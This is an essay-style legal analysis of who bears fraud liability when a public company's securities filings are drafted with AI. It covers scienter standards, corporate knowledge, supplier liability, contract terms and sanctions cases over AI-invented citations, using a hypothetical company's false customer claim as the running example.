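The Supreme Court held in *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976) that carelessness is not enough to prove fraud. Leston Nay, the president of a small Chicago brokerage, had persuaded customers to invest in escrow accounts that did not exist. The accounting firm Ernst & Ernst audited the brokerage for about two decades without discovering the scheme. Nay let nobody else open his mail, and the customers argued that a proper audit would have uncovered this rule and then the fraud. They accused the firm of "inexcusable negligence" but not of deliberate fraud.

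The Court ruled against the customers, holding that investors cannot recover damages under Rule 10b-5 without scienter, "a mental state embracing intent to deceive, manipulate, or defraud". It relied partly on the statute behind the rule, which uses the words "manipulative", "device" and "contrivance". It also noted that where Congress did allow suits for negligence, as in Section 11, Congress attached procedural limits. If Rule 10b-5 also allowed negligence suits, investors could use it to avoid those limits.

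In a footnote, the Court left open whether recklessness could count. Most appeals courts now accept it, but by recklessness they mean something much worse than ordinary carelessness. Judge Richard Posner (2008), in *Makor Issues & Rights, Ltd. v. Tellabs Inc.*, quotes a definition of recklessness as an extreme departure from ordinary care. The danger must also be either known to the defendant or "so obvious that the defendant must have been ...". Posner adds that someone who knows facts pointing to a risk cannot ignore them and plead ignorance. For opinions and predictions, the Sixth Circuit (2014), in *In re Omnicare*, requires actual knowledge that the statement was false.

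National Law Review's *Can AI Act With Scienter?* (2024) suggests that the question may be whether drafting disclosures with AI is itself reckless. That argument would be hard to win now that so many companies draft this way. It would be stronger against a company that published a model's draft without any check. About two in five of the investment memos in Luo and colleagues' study contradicted their sources somewhere, which suggests that the danger is obvious. The company could reply that the risk in any one sentence was small, since only 1% to 2% of individual claims contradicted the sources. But the rate per memo seems more relevant, because the decision to skip the check affects the whole document.

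### What investors must show before they see the evidence

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act requires a complaint to state specific facts that support a "strong inference" of scienter. Congress wanted a uniform standard but produced "disarray among the circuit courts", according to the Harvard Law Review's *Private Securities Litigation Reform Act* (2007). Justice Ginsburg (2007), in *Tellabs, Inc. v. Makor Issues & Rights, Ltd.*, wrote the Supreme Court opinion that settled the standard. A judge applies it in three steps:

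1. Accept the complaint's factual allegations as true.
2. Decide whether all of them together support a strong inference of scienter.
3. Compare that inference with the innocent explanations. The suit continues only if the inference is "cogent and at least as compelling as any opposing inference".

A tie therefore favours the investor. But with an AI draft, the company nearly always has a plausible innocent explanation, that the model made a mistake and nobody noticed. The evidence against that explanation would be in the prompts, the checker's warnings and the provenance records. The company holds all of these, and the Act normally lets it withhold them until the judge decides whether to dismiss the suit.

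Investors often rely on former employees instead. In May 2026, a California judge allowed a suit against ChargePoint, which sells chargers for electric vehicles, to proceed after dismissing earlier versions of the complaint. Goodwin's *Securities Snapshot* (2026) reports that the new version matched each disputed statement with facts that allegedly made it false when the company made it. The complaint's sources included nine former employees. The same month, a Wisconsin judge ordered a law firm to pay about $287,000 over a complaint that asserted scienter but gave no specific facts to show it.

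### Whose state of mind counts as the company's?

A company can act only through people, so a court has to decide whose state of mind counts as the company's. Federal appeals courts disagree about this.

The Fifth Circuit, whose territory includes Texas, takes the narrowest view. In *Southland* (2004), it looked only at the officials who made, ordered or approved a statement, or who supplied information or wording for it. It refused to combine what different employees knew. Suppose one Larkmere employee knew that the two buyers had the same owner, and another knew how much each buyer had paid. Neither would have known that the customer claim was false, so the company would not have had scienter. Under *Southland*, signing a document can connect an officer to a statement in it, but holding a job title does not.

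A federal judge in Texas gave a jury a similar rule in a 2026 trial over Exxon's annual report for 2015. Investors said the report misstated the company's oil reserves and hid a fall in the value of its gas assets. The judge told the jurors that at least one official must have had the required state of mind, and that they could not piece it together from what several people knew. The jury cleared Exxon and three former executives of all claims. Goodwin considers the instruction particularly important to the outcome, but it cannot explain why the jury also cleared the executives, whose own states of mind were at issue.

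Posner's Seventh Circuit opinion in *Makor* lets investors proceed with a fraud suit without naming the person who knew the statement was false. Tellabs, which made equipment for telephone networks, had said that demand for its two main products was strong. According to the complaint, it was sending customers tens of millions of dollars' worth of one product they had not ordered and had not shipped any of the other. Posner thought it "exceedingly unlikely" that senior managers had merely repeated someone else's mistake about such important products. He gave the hypothetical example of General Motors announcing that it had sold a million SUVs when it had sold none. Officials who knew the business would have approved such an announcement, so a court could infer that somebody had lied.

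Posner's other example is much closer to the case of an AI draft. A clerk accidentally overstates earnings, colleagues pass the figure up the line in good faith, and senior managers announce it. Posner concludes that the company would have no scienter, even if the managers carelessly missed the error. The result should be the same if a model had made the clerk's mistake.

The Second Circuit took a similar position in *Teamsters v. Dynex* (2008). It held that investors do not always have to show scienter for a named officer, as the Sixth Circuit explains in its survey of these cases. The investors in *Dynex* still lost because their complaint did not identify information that would have shown the company's statements were misleading.

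The Sixth Circuit saw problems with both a narrow and a broad rule. A company could exploit a narrow rule by keeping bad news away from the people who write its reports. Under a broad one, it could be liable because a junior employee in another country knew something. *In re Omnicare* therefore lists the people whose states of mind matter:

- the person who made the statement
- anyone who authorised, requested, prepared, reviewed or approved it, or supplied information for it
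- any senior manager or director who later ratified, recklessly disregarded or tolerated it.

The court took this list from an article by Patricia Abril and Ann Morales Olazábal but left out one item, the corporation itself, as "highly theoretical". This matters for AI drafting because every remaining item is a person.

In 2016, the same court applied its rule narrowly in a case about General Cable. The executive responsible for the company's Brazilian operations allegedly knew about theft and accounting errors but sent misleading figures to head office. Simpson Thacher's *Sixth Circuit* (2016) explains that the court attributed his knowledge to the company, but not his state of mind, because he had made no public misstatement. This is hard to reconcile with the rule's list, which includes people who supply information. The court upheld the dismissal of the suit because it found the innocent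 explanation stronger, namely that local managers had overridden the accounting procedures and head office had relied on the resulting figures.

### If nobody checked the sentence

Suppose Larkmere's finance chief signs the annual report and nobody has checked the customer claim against any record. In any of these courts, investors would probably focus on the finance chief, because that person signed the report.

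The case would depend largely on what the finance chief believed about the checking. If they thought the controller's staff had checked the claims, they were probably careless at worst, like the managers in Posner's example. If they knew nobody had, they published a thousand claims without knowing whether any were right, which looks much more like recklessness. An officer who never opened the report but certified that they had reviewed it would also have lied about their own conduct. That lie would not prove they knew the customer claim was false, but it would make an innocent explanation less convincing.

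Investors probably could not use the inference in *Makor*, because the difference between 10% and 11.2% is too small. They could if one customer had supplied 80% of revenue, since any senior officer who read the sentence would have known it was false. Even then, AI drafting weakens the inference, because the inference assumes that officials who know the facts approve dramatic statements. A company could argue that no such official had read the sentence, but that would come close to admitting recklessness.

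### If someone dismissed a warning

Now suppose a checker warned that the two buyers had the same owner and together accounted for more than 10% of revenue, and the assistant controller dismissed the warning. Investors have a better case here because a person was shown the relevant facts. The Sixth Circuit considers nine factors when it looks for scienter, including a gap between internal reports and public statements and disregard of the latest information.

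Much would depend on why the assistant controller dismissed the warning. If their note read "separate companies, so separate customers", they misunderstood the accounting standard but might have believed the claim. Or they might have cleared the warning without reading it, along with the 180 or so false alarms that a tool like GauntletScore could raise on a filing with 1,000 claims. That would be careless, and perhaps reckless if they knew some warnings were likely to be serious. If they understood the warning and wanted to hide the customer from investors, they intended to deceive.

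Even then, a court would have to decide whether the assistant controller's state of mind counts as Larkmere's. Under *Southland*, it might count if the assistant controller was an official who approved the sentence. The Sixth Circuit's list expressly includes reviewers, but the General Cable decision suggests that their recklessness may not count if they made no public statement. Investors would have a much stronger case if the warning had also reached the finance chief.

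### If the model had the contrary record

In the third version, the model's context (the text it received before writing) included the ownership file, but the model still wrote the false sentence. No employee had opened the file. Under all three approaches, investors would probably lose unless they could show that a person was reckless. The model supplied wording, as some of the officials in *Southland* might have done, but it was not an official.

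A court could still ask whether Larkmere "knew" the file's contents because its model had received the file. But receiving information is weak evidence that a model used it correctly. In the memo study, one agent often stated that a company had not disclosed a figure, even though the figure was in the agent's folder. It would be odd to infer an intention to deceive from each of those errors.

General Cable's investors lost even though the court attributed the executive's knowledge to the company, because they also had to show that the company had acted with scienter. By the same reasoning, Larkmere's investors would need to show more than that the file contradicted the report, even if the file counted as corporate knowledge.

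The answer changes if a person used the model to avoid finding out. Suppose the finance chief suspected that the buyers were related and left the file to the model so that no employee would read it. The finance chief would have been aware of the risk, and a court could find them reckless without deciding anything about the model's knowledge.

### Three theories of software and intent

Some lawyers treat software as an instrument and ask only what the people using it knew or intended. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, takes this view of computer programs. A Singapore judge took a similar approach in *B2C2 v Quoine* (2019), a dispute over cryptocurrency trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market price. He looked at what the programmer had known, but those programs always gave the same output for the same input.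 A language model may give different outputs for the same input, and the people who built it never saw Larkmere's files, so a court would have to look instead at the people who used it.

The best objection is that a company could know less as it gave more work to models. If models read the contracts, wrote the report and checked it, there might be no person whose knowledge would make a false statement fraudulent. Recklessness covers people who deliberately avoid the facts, but not a company that sincerely trusts its software too much.

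To close this gap, law professor Mihailis Diamantis argues in *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020) that the law should sometimes treat a company as knowing the information on its servers and as intending the decisions of its automated systems. On this view, Larkmere might have known about the common ownership even though no employee did.

A large company's servers probably contain evidence against almost any false statement it makes. If all that evidence counted as the company's knowledge, Rule 10b-5 would come close to imposing liability without fault, which *Hochfelder* rules out. A court could instead count only the records the model received for the task, but then Larkmere would be safer withholding the ownership file, even though giving it to the model makes a correct draft more likely.

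Other scholars would ask whether the company had supervised the system properly instead of looking for intent. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024) that the law should judge AI by objective standards and hold the people and companies that use it responsible for reducing its risks. That would mean asking whether Larkmere had given the model the right records and had someone check the result.

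This theory best describes what went wrong at Larkmere, but under Rule 10b-5 it conflicts directly with *Hochfelder*. A duty of reasonable supervision is a negligence standard, and the Supreme Court held that the SEC's rule cannot reach further than the statute that authorizes it. Congress would therefore have to change the law to allow liability on this theory.

Courts could address some of these cases by asking whether managers supervised recklessly. In a 1985 case about Warner Communications, a New York judge suggested that investors might succeed if management "had recklessly failed to set up a procedure" for giving the market correct information. The Fifth Circuit quoted this in a footnote to *Southland*, emphasizing the need for recklessness. This approach would cover executives who published AI drafts knowing that nobody was checking them, but not executives who had set up a reasonable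 check that missed the ownership file.

### The UK rule

UK law specifies more directly whose knowledge counts. Section 90A and Schedule 10A of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 make listed companies liable for some false statements in annual reports and other information they publish to the market. Investors can sue if they reasonably relied on the information in buying, selling or continuing to hold securities. Under Rule 10b-5, by contrast, an investor who merely kept their shares cannot sue.

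The company is liable for an untrue or misleading statement only if a person discharging managerial responsibilities knew that it was untrue or misleading, or was reckless about whether it was. In a company with a board, these people are the directors. English courts take the meaning of "reckless" from *Derry v Peek* (1889), a leading case on deceit. Under that meaning, a person is reckless if they make a statement without caring whether it is true. A director who honestly believes a statement is not reckless, even if they were careless in believing it.

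If Larkmere were a UK listed company, the assistant controller's decision to dismiss the warning would not make the company liable unless a director also knew the claim was false or was reckless about whether it was true. The contents of the model's context would not count as a director's knowledge. If nobody had checked the report and the directors knew this, investors could argue that the directors had no honest belief in the claim and did not care whether it was true. If the directors had wrongly but honestly assumed that staff had checked the report, the suit would probably fail.

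The test for omissions is even stricter, because a director must have known that leaving out the fact was a dishonest concealment. If the model did not mention the end of the $15.0m contract and no director thought about it, investors could not win on the omission alone. They would have to argue that "driven mainly by services" was itself misleading and that a director knew this or did not care.

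## Can the company pass the blame to the supplier of the tool?

If a model wrote Larkmere's false claim about its customers, the company may want the model's supplier to pay for the consequences. Investors or the SEC could sue the supplier directly, or Larkmere could pay the investors and then try to recover the money from the supplier, but US law makes both difficult.

### Who "makes" a statement

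Rule 10b-5(b) applies to anyone who "makes" an untrue statement of material fact. In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), the Supreme Court decided 5–4 who "makes" a statement. The Janus mutual funds' prospectuses suggested that the funds would discourage market timing, a way of profiting from delays in how funds calculate their prices. New York's attorney general alleged that Janus had secretly allowed it. Shares in the parent company fell nearly 25%, and shareholders sued, arguing that the funds' management company had made the false statements because it had helped write the prospectuses.

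The Court ruled that the maker of a statement is the person or entity with ultimate authority over it, including its content and whether and how to communicate it. In the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, the Court compared someone who helps prepare a statement to a speechwriter. Even if the speechwriter chooses every word, the speaker controls the speech and takes the credit or blame. The fund had made the statements because it was a separate legal entity with its own trustees and a legal duty to file the prospectuses. This protected the management company, even though all the fund's officers were also officers of the management company.

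The government had asked the Court to read "make" as "create", which would have let investors sue someone who provided false information that another person used in a statement. That reading would have left a model's supplier much more exposed to lawsuits.

Under the Court's reading, a supplier has even less control than a speechwriter. It provides software, usually without knowing what Larkmere is writing, and cannot decide whether Larkmere files the result. A firm whose software formats the report and sends it to the SEC is in a similar position. The Court said that someone who hosts a document on a website does not make the statements in it, just as the SEC does not make the statements in the prospectuses on its own site. Proskauer's *Supreme Court Narrowly Defines Those Who “Make” Actionable Statements under Rule 10b-5* (2011) notes that the ruling protects many people who help prepare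 filings and press releases.

Now suppose Larkmere lets an AI agent write and publish earnings releases without anyone's approval. The agent chooses the words and the moment, but Larkmere gave it access and can take that access away. Larkmere would almost certainly be the maker, because the test in *Janus* depends on who has authority, not on whether they use it. (Whether Larkmere also had scienter is a separate question.)

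A supplier could become a maker if it took control, for instance by filing a report under Larkmere's name that Larkmere had not authorised. The Court pointed out that nobody had accused the Janus management company of doing this.

Adding "drafted with AI" to a report would not have the same effect. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *U.S. Supreme Court Limits Scope of Primary Liability Under Federal Securities Laws* suggests that publicly attributing a statement to someone can be enough to make them liable. The Court's opinion treats attribution only as strong evidence of who made a statement. Either way, a general notice about AI does not attribute any particular claim to the supplier.

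### Investors can seldom sue helpers

Investors could argue instead that the supplier helped Larkmere to mislead them. The Supreme Court ruled out most such claims in *Central Bank of Denver v. First Interstate Bank of Denver* (1994), which held that private investors cannot sue under Rule 10b-5 for aiding and abetting. In that case, a bank was supposed to check a bond issuer's valuation of the property behind its bonds, and investors claimed that the bank had delayed the check. The main reasons for the ruling, as Guisado (2012) explains in *Maker's Mark*, were that the statute does not mention aiding and abetting and that investors could otherwise win without having relied on anything the helper said or did.

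The bank's job resembles that of an AI checker. If a checker passes Larkmere's false customer claim, the company becomes more confident in the claim, but investors never see the checker's result and so cannot rely on it.

In *Stoneridge Investment Partners v. Scientific-Atlanta* (2008), two equipment suppliers had allegedly backdated contracts and joined in sham deals that let Charter, a cable television company, inflate its revenue. The Court still ruled for the suppliers, because the public had not known of the deals and nothing the suppliers did made it "necessary or inevitable" for Charter to record them as it did. A supplier whose model made an unintended error should have an even stronger defence.

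That reasoning applies less well if an agent publishes without approval, since nobody at Larkmere decides whether to use the agent's words. But Larkmere would have chosen to let the agent publish that way, and investors would still have to prove the supplier's scienter.

### Spreading a false statement knowingly

Someone who is not the maker of a false statement can still commit fraud by passing it on. Francis Lorenzo, an investment banker, emailed investors false statements that his boss had supplied. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Lorenzo v. SEC* reports that he signed the emails but testified that he sent them at his boss's direction. The SEC fined him $15,000 and barred him from the securities industry for life.

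In *Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019), the Supreme Court assumed that Lorenzo was not the maker of the false statements but upheld the finding of fraud by six votes to two. According to NYU's *Lorenzo v. SEC*, the Court held that people who spread false statements to potential investors with intent to defraud can be liable under paragraphs (a) and (c) of Rule 10b-5, which cover fraudulent schemes and practices. Justice Thomas warned in dissent that the decision would make *Janus* a "dead letter". The majority replied that *Janus* would still protect people who neither make nor spread a false statement, as Reed Smith (2019) explains.

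Most model suppliers do neither. A filing-software firm does send its customers' documents to the public, so its main protection is that it has no intent to defraud. It would lose that protection if it knew Larkmere's release was false and sent it to investors to deceive them. Private investors who sued the firm would also have to prove reliance.

### What the SEC can do

The SEC can sue helpers whom investors cannot. Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, it has been able to sue anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives substantial assistance to another person's violation of the Securities Exchange Act. The violation does not have to be fraud, so the SEC could try to show that a supplier had recklessly helped Larkmere file an inaccurate annual report, even if everyone at Larkmere believed the report was accurate.

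Suppose a supplier learns that an update to its tool sometimes swaps this year's figures with last year's, but keeps selling the tool and warns nobody. Larkmere then files a report with the wrong revenue. The SEC could plausibly argue that the supplier was reckless. The supplier would reply that selling faulty software to thousands of customers is not substantial assistance to a violation by one of them.

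The SEC has less to prove when it seeks only a cease-and-desist order, which it can issue against someone who caused a violation through an act they knew or should have known would contribute to it. In *KPMG v. SEC* (2002), a federal appeals court accepted that negligence is enough when the violation does not require scienter. This is probably the broadest way to hold a careless supplier liable, but it does not give investors a right to sue for damages.

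A different problem arises if an engineer at the supplier secretly alters the tool so that it understates customers' debts, then trades on the false reports. Larkmere, though innocent, would be the maker of its report, and the guilty engineer would not. Justice Breyer raised the same concern in his *Janus* dissent, about guilty managers who fool an honest board. *Lorenzo* may help the SEC here, because paragraphs (a) and (c) do not require a maker. The *Janus* majority also left open whether a separate section of the Exchange Act covers people who act through innocent intermediaries.

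### What the contract allows

Larkmere has a contract with its supplier, which investors do not. But contracts for business software usually leave most of the risk with the customer. The wording varies, and large customers can negotiate, but these terms are common:

| Term | What it usually does | Effect on a claim by Larkmere |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty disclaimer | The supplier does not promise accurate output | A false sentence is not a breach by itself |
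| Accuracy warning | The customer accepts that output may be wrong and agrees to review it | The supplier can blame the loss on Larkmere's review |
| Exclusion of indirect losses | The supplier does not pay for lost profits and similar losses | Larkmere may be unable to recover what it paid investors |
| Liability cap | The supplier pays no more than a set amount, often a year's fees | Larkmere recovers only a small part of a large loss |
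| Indemnity | The supplier covers certain claims by outsiders, typically over intellectual property | An investor's claim over a false filing is usually outside it |

The cap alone could make a claim barely worth bringing. In the earlier example of a share sale, Larkmere owed investors $10m under Section 11. If it paid $200,000 a year for the tool and the cap was one year's fees, it could recover at most 2% of what it owed. Full recovery would need a cap of 50 times the annual fee. A supplier with 500 such customers would take in $100m a year in fees, and ten claims of this size would use up a full year's fees.

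There may also be more than one supplier. Larkmere might buy a drafting tool from a disclosure-software firm, which pays a model developer. Larkmere would then normally have no contract with the developer. If the software firm promised Larkmere more than the developer promised the software firm, the software firm would have to cover the difference itself.

A promise that every sentence will be true is therefore expensive and hard to get. Larkmere has a better chance of negotiating promises about things the supplier controls, such as inserting each figure from the field named in its pointer, keeping logs, giving notice before changing the model and reporting known faults quickly. It could also prove a breach of these promises more easily. Courts in many states will not enforce a liability cap if the supplier committed fraud or was grossly negligent, so a cap might not protect a supplier that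 hid a serious fault.

None of this would help Larkmere with its customer claim. The model never received the ownership file, so the tool could have worked as the supplier promised and still produced the false sentence.

### Would a court enforce an indemnity?

Even if a supplier agreed to cover investors' claims, a court might refuse to enforce the agreement. In *Globus v. Law Research Service* (1969), a federal appeals court did not let an underwriter that knew of a misstatement recover its losses from the issuer. In *Eichenholtz v. Brennan* (1995), another appeals court refused to enforce an agreement to cover an underwriter's losses, even if the underwriter had only been negligent. Both courts were concerned that underwriters would investigate less carefully if someone else had promised to pay.

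The same concern applies to Larkmere, which would have less reason to check its report if the supplier covered every mistake. But the underwriters in those cases wanted to shift liability to the issuer, and an AI supplier normally has no duties to the issuer's investors. Its promise to cover Larkmere's mistakes would look more like insurance, which companies may buy against many securities claims. Both sides would therefore have good arguments if Larkmere had made an honest mistake, but Larkmere would probably lose if it had committed fraud.

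Securities law also lets some defendants make others who are liable to the investors for the same loss pay a share (called "contribution"). This rarely helps against a supplier, because the supplier usually isn't liable to the investors.

### Suing in negligence

If Larkmere sued the supplier for negligence to avoid the contract's limits, it would face the economic loss rule, which generally prevents a buyer from using negligence law to recover purely financial losses from a defective product. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), faulty turbines on oil tankers had damaged only themselves. The Supreme Court held, under maritime law, that the companies chartering the ships could not sue the manufacturer in tort (the law of civil wrongs outside contract). It reasoned that commercial buyers can negotiate warranties and prices to deal with this risk.

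States apply the rule differently, and many make an exception for negligent misrepresentation by a business that supplies information to guide others. Larkmere could argue that an AI supplier is such a business. The supplier would answer that it sells software, and that Larkmere could not reasonably rely on output it had agreed to check.

A customer without such a contract can do better. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction afterwards. The airline's policy, correctly stated on another page of its website, did not allow this. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

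Air Canada denied responsibility for what its chatbot told Moffatt. The tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that Moffatt had no reason to think one part more reliable than another.

The decision does not bind other courts and does not concern securities. But a US court would probably be just as unimpressed if Larkmere argued that its drafting tool was responsible for its own statements. The case leaves open whether Air Canada could have recovered the money from whoever built the chatbot, and Larkmere would face the same question with its own supplier.

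### Proposals to move liability to developers

*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, October 2026) describes Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act. The bill would clarify AI developers' liability when their agents cause harm and make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

The SAFE AI Act could go further. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), its discussion draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, had released an outline of the bill on 19 November 2026. The announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), emphasises safety frameworks, incident reporting and civil penalties. As of early December the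 bill was still a draft, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

The draft's description would fit an agent that broke into another company's computers well, but it would not fit a false sentence in Larkmere's annual report, because Larkmere publishes the report as its own statement. Investors would have a better argument if an agent had published the sentence without approval, but they would still have to persuade a court that publishing it was an action "against" them. If Congress wants suppliers to answer to investors, it can say so directly by changing the securities law that *Central Bank* and *Janus* interpret.

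The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove that a faulty AI system had caused harm. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for rules on dividing responsibility between the businesses that build AI and those that use it. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, but it compensates individuals for injury, property damage and lost data, so it would not cover Larkmere's payments to investors.

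### Who should bear the loss?

The case for leaving liability with the company is strongest for errors like Larkmere's customer claim. Larkmere decides what to publish, and only Larkmere has the ownership file. If the supplier had to pay for such errors, it would need to inspect its customers' contracts and ledgers or charge every customer for the mistakes of the careless ones. Larkmere would also have less reason to look for the file.

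Hidden faults are different because Larkmere can test a tool's output but can't inspect the model or know that an update has changed how the model reads tables. It also sees too few errors to recognise a pattern. In the memo study, for example, the GPT-5.5 agent's 132 false statements about undisclosed figures came to fewer than two per company per year. Each company might dismiss its few as isolated mistakes, but a supplier that saw all 132 would probably realise something was wrong.

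There is also less incentive to fix a fault that many customers share. Suppose a fault costs each of 1,000 customers $20,000 in extra checking, and the supplier could fix it for $2m. Fixing it would save customers $20m in total, but no customer would pay more than $20,000 towards it. Competition gives the supplier some reason to act, but only if customers notice the fault and can easily switch to another tool.

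Letting investors sue the supplier directly would be drastic, because one fault in its tool could lead to lawsuits from the shareholders of hundreds of companies. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a case about careless auditors, the New York judge Benjamin Cardozo warned against liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Investors could also have to wait while the company and the supplier blamed each other.

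It would be better to keep the company liable to investors and let it recover part of the loss from the supplier when a hidden fault in the tool caused the error. Contracts could do this without a new law, but suppliers have little reason to offer it while customers accept the usual caps on liability. A narrow law could instead stop suppliers from disclaiming liability for faults they knew about and did not disclose. Many suppliers cannot see their customers' confidential drafts, so customers would also need a way to report errors without revealing unpublished results.

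## What checking would count as reasonable?

Larkmere can't pass the blame to its supplier, so its directors and officers will have to defend how they checked the draft. No court seems to have decided what counts as a reasonable check of an AI-drafted securities filing. The closest guide is what judges have said to lawyers who filed AI drafts without checking them.

### The duty of inquiry in court papers

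Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers almost every paper a party files in a federal civil case. By filing a paper, a lawyer certifies that its legal arguments have a basis in law and that its factual claims have, or probably will have, evidence behind them. The lawyer must have reached that view "after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", so an honest belief is not enough. The circumstances listed in the rule's official notes include how much time the lawyer had and whether they had to rely on a client for the facts.

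In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), a family blamed a hoverboard for a house fire. Hobbs and Hinson note that the family's lawyers filed a motion citing nine cases supplied by their firm's AI tool, eight of which did not exist. The judge fined the lawyer who drafted the motion $3,000 and removed him from the case. He also fined two colleagues $1,000 each, because their signatures were on the motion and they had not read it.

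Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of such decisions. It held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). The quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better models. The database covers only decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so it leaves out errors that nobody noticed.

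The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Colorado, Wyoming and four other states, has gone furthest. In December 2025, it gave a litigant's misuse of AI as an alternative reason for dismissing her appeal (Tenth Circuit, 2025). Two months later, it ordered a lawyer to pay $1,000 in a case against Frontier Airlines (Colorado Politics, 2026). In September 2026, it proposed a rule for any filing prepared with generative AI. According to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026), the filer would have to certify that a person had checked that the authorities exist, the quotations are accurate, and the citations and legal analysis are reliable.

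The Tenth Circuit has since adopted a rule requiring filers to certify that a person verified all cited authorities and quotations, according to Henderson (2026) in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*. If filers break the rule, the court can treat the affected argument as waived, strike the document, decide the appeal against them or order them to pay money. The court's *FRAP and Local Rules* page shows that it published its 2027 rules on 20 November and that they take effect on 1 January.

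A certificate identifies someone who has vouched for the check, which makes it harder for each drafter in a group to assume that another did it. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, one judge's *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* requires everyone who helped draft a filing to sign the certificate. A person must also have reviewed any AI-written language for accuracy, even if someone edited it later. Critics say such rules add nothing, and they are right that the duty to check is old. The Fifth Circuit dropped a similar plan in 2024 after lawyers objected that the existing rules were enough, and Law Week Colorado's *Rule 11 Is enough* makes the same argument.

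### When the draft gets the facts wrong

Nearly all these cases are about invented law, while Larkmere's problem is a false description of its own records. A few courts have dealt with problems closer to Larkmere's.

Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), relaying a Guardian report, describes a police officer in England who gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with an assault victim's mother and asked it for a victim statement that would "achieve the highest sentence". The Court of Appeal said that "no police officer should ever prepare a witness statement" in this way, but it left the offender's four-year sentence in place. A checker could have compared each line of the statement with the transcript, but a statement written to secure the highest sentence could pass that check and still exaggerate.

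In *Concord Music v. Anthropic* (2025), a copyright case in California, Anthropic's lawyers asked Claude to format a reference in an expert's sworn declaration. The article was real and the link worked, but Claude's version had the wrong title and authors. The firm did a manual check but missed the errors. The judge struck part of the declaration.

The most useful case for a company, *Business Guides v. Chromatic Communications* (1991), predates language models. Business Guides published trade directories and planted false entries in them to catch copiers. It sued a competitor, Chromatic, and listed ten planted entries that it said Chromatic had copied. The judge's law clerk telephoned the businesses and found within an hour that nine of the ten entries contained nothing false, so they could not have been plants. The Supreme Court upheld sanctions of nearly $14,000 against the company itself,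 which had signed the papers, even though it believed what it had signed.

Some newer rules expressly cover facts. Connecticut's state judges require filers to verify AI-produced evidence as well as citations, and threaten to end the cases of those who don't, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. In October 2025, a federal court in Texas extended its verification rule from people without lawyers to everyone. JD Supra's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule* explains that the court had seen more and more filings with unverified facts.

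### How far this carries to securities filings

Rule 11 does not cover annual reports, but its test resembles the one that directors and underwriters face under the due diligence defence. Both depend on what the signer did before believing the document. A court would probably also ask, as in *Business Guides*, how easily someone could have found the error. Asking whether any of Larkmere's large customers are related would take less than an hour.

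The person checking also has to be able to recognise a mistake. Reason's *AI-Generated Briefing Must Be Cite-Checked by Lawyer, Not Just a Paralegal* (2026) makes this point about court papers in its title. At Larkmere, someone who did not know that the accounting standard combines customers under common control could compare the sentence carefully with the ledger and still find nothing wrong.

The court cases give less guidance on how much checking is enough. Most of the sanctioned lawyers had done none, so judges did not have to decide whether a careful but imperfect check was enough. Citations are also easier to check, because anyone can look up a published case, whereas Larkmere's ownership file is private. No amount of checking protects Larkmere itself from a Section 11 claim.

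For everyone else who faces such a claim, the SEC's Rule 176 lists circumstances that bear on whether an investigation was reasonable. They include the type of company, the person's position, and whether the person reasonably relied on employees whose duties should have given them knowledge of the facts. The last circumstance can cover a director who relies on a contracts manager to confirm a statement, but not one who relies on an AI model, because a model is not an employee and has no duties.

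Doing what other companies do may not be enough either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided with working radios. Few tugs carried radios then, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable anyway because an industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. An investor could make the same argument against a company that drafts disclosures with AI but does not run cheap automatic checks.

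### The controls a company must have

Whatever a court later decides about one sentence, SEC Rule 13a-15 requires public companies to maintain two overlapping sets of controls:

| | Disclosure controls | Internal control over financial reporting |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Everything the company must disclose in its SEC reports | The financial statements, including the notes |
| Purpose | The right information reaches management in time to decide what to disclose | Reasonable assurance that the statements are reliable |
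| Management evaluates it | Every quarter | Every year, against a recognised framework |
| Larkmere's customer claim | Covered in the MD&A and in the notes | Covered in the notes |

The SEC can enforce the first set without proving that a report was false. In 2021, First American, a title insurer, agreed to pay $487,616 over its disclosure controls. The executives who approved its public statements about a flaw that exposed customers' documents did not know that its security staff had known about the flaw for months. Larkmere had a similar problem, because the people who needed its ownership file never received it.

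If Larkmere also left the customer out of the notes, its managers would have to consider whether the company had a material weakness. A material weakness is a control deficiency that creates a reasonable possibility of the company failing to prevent or catch a material misstatement in time. A company with a material weakness cannot report that its internal control over financial reporting is effective.

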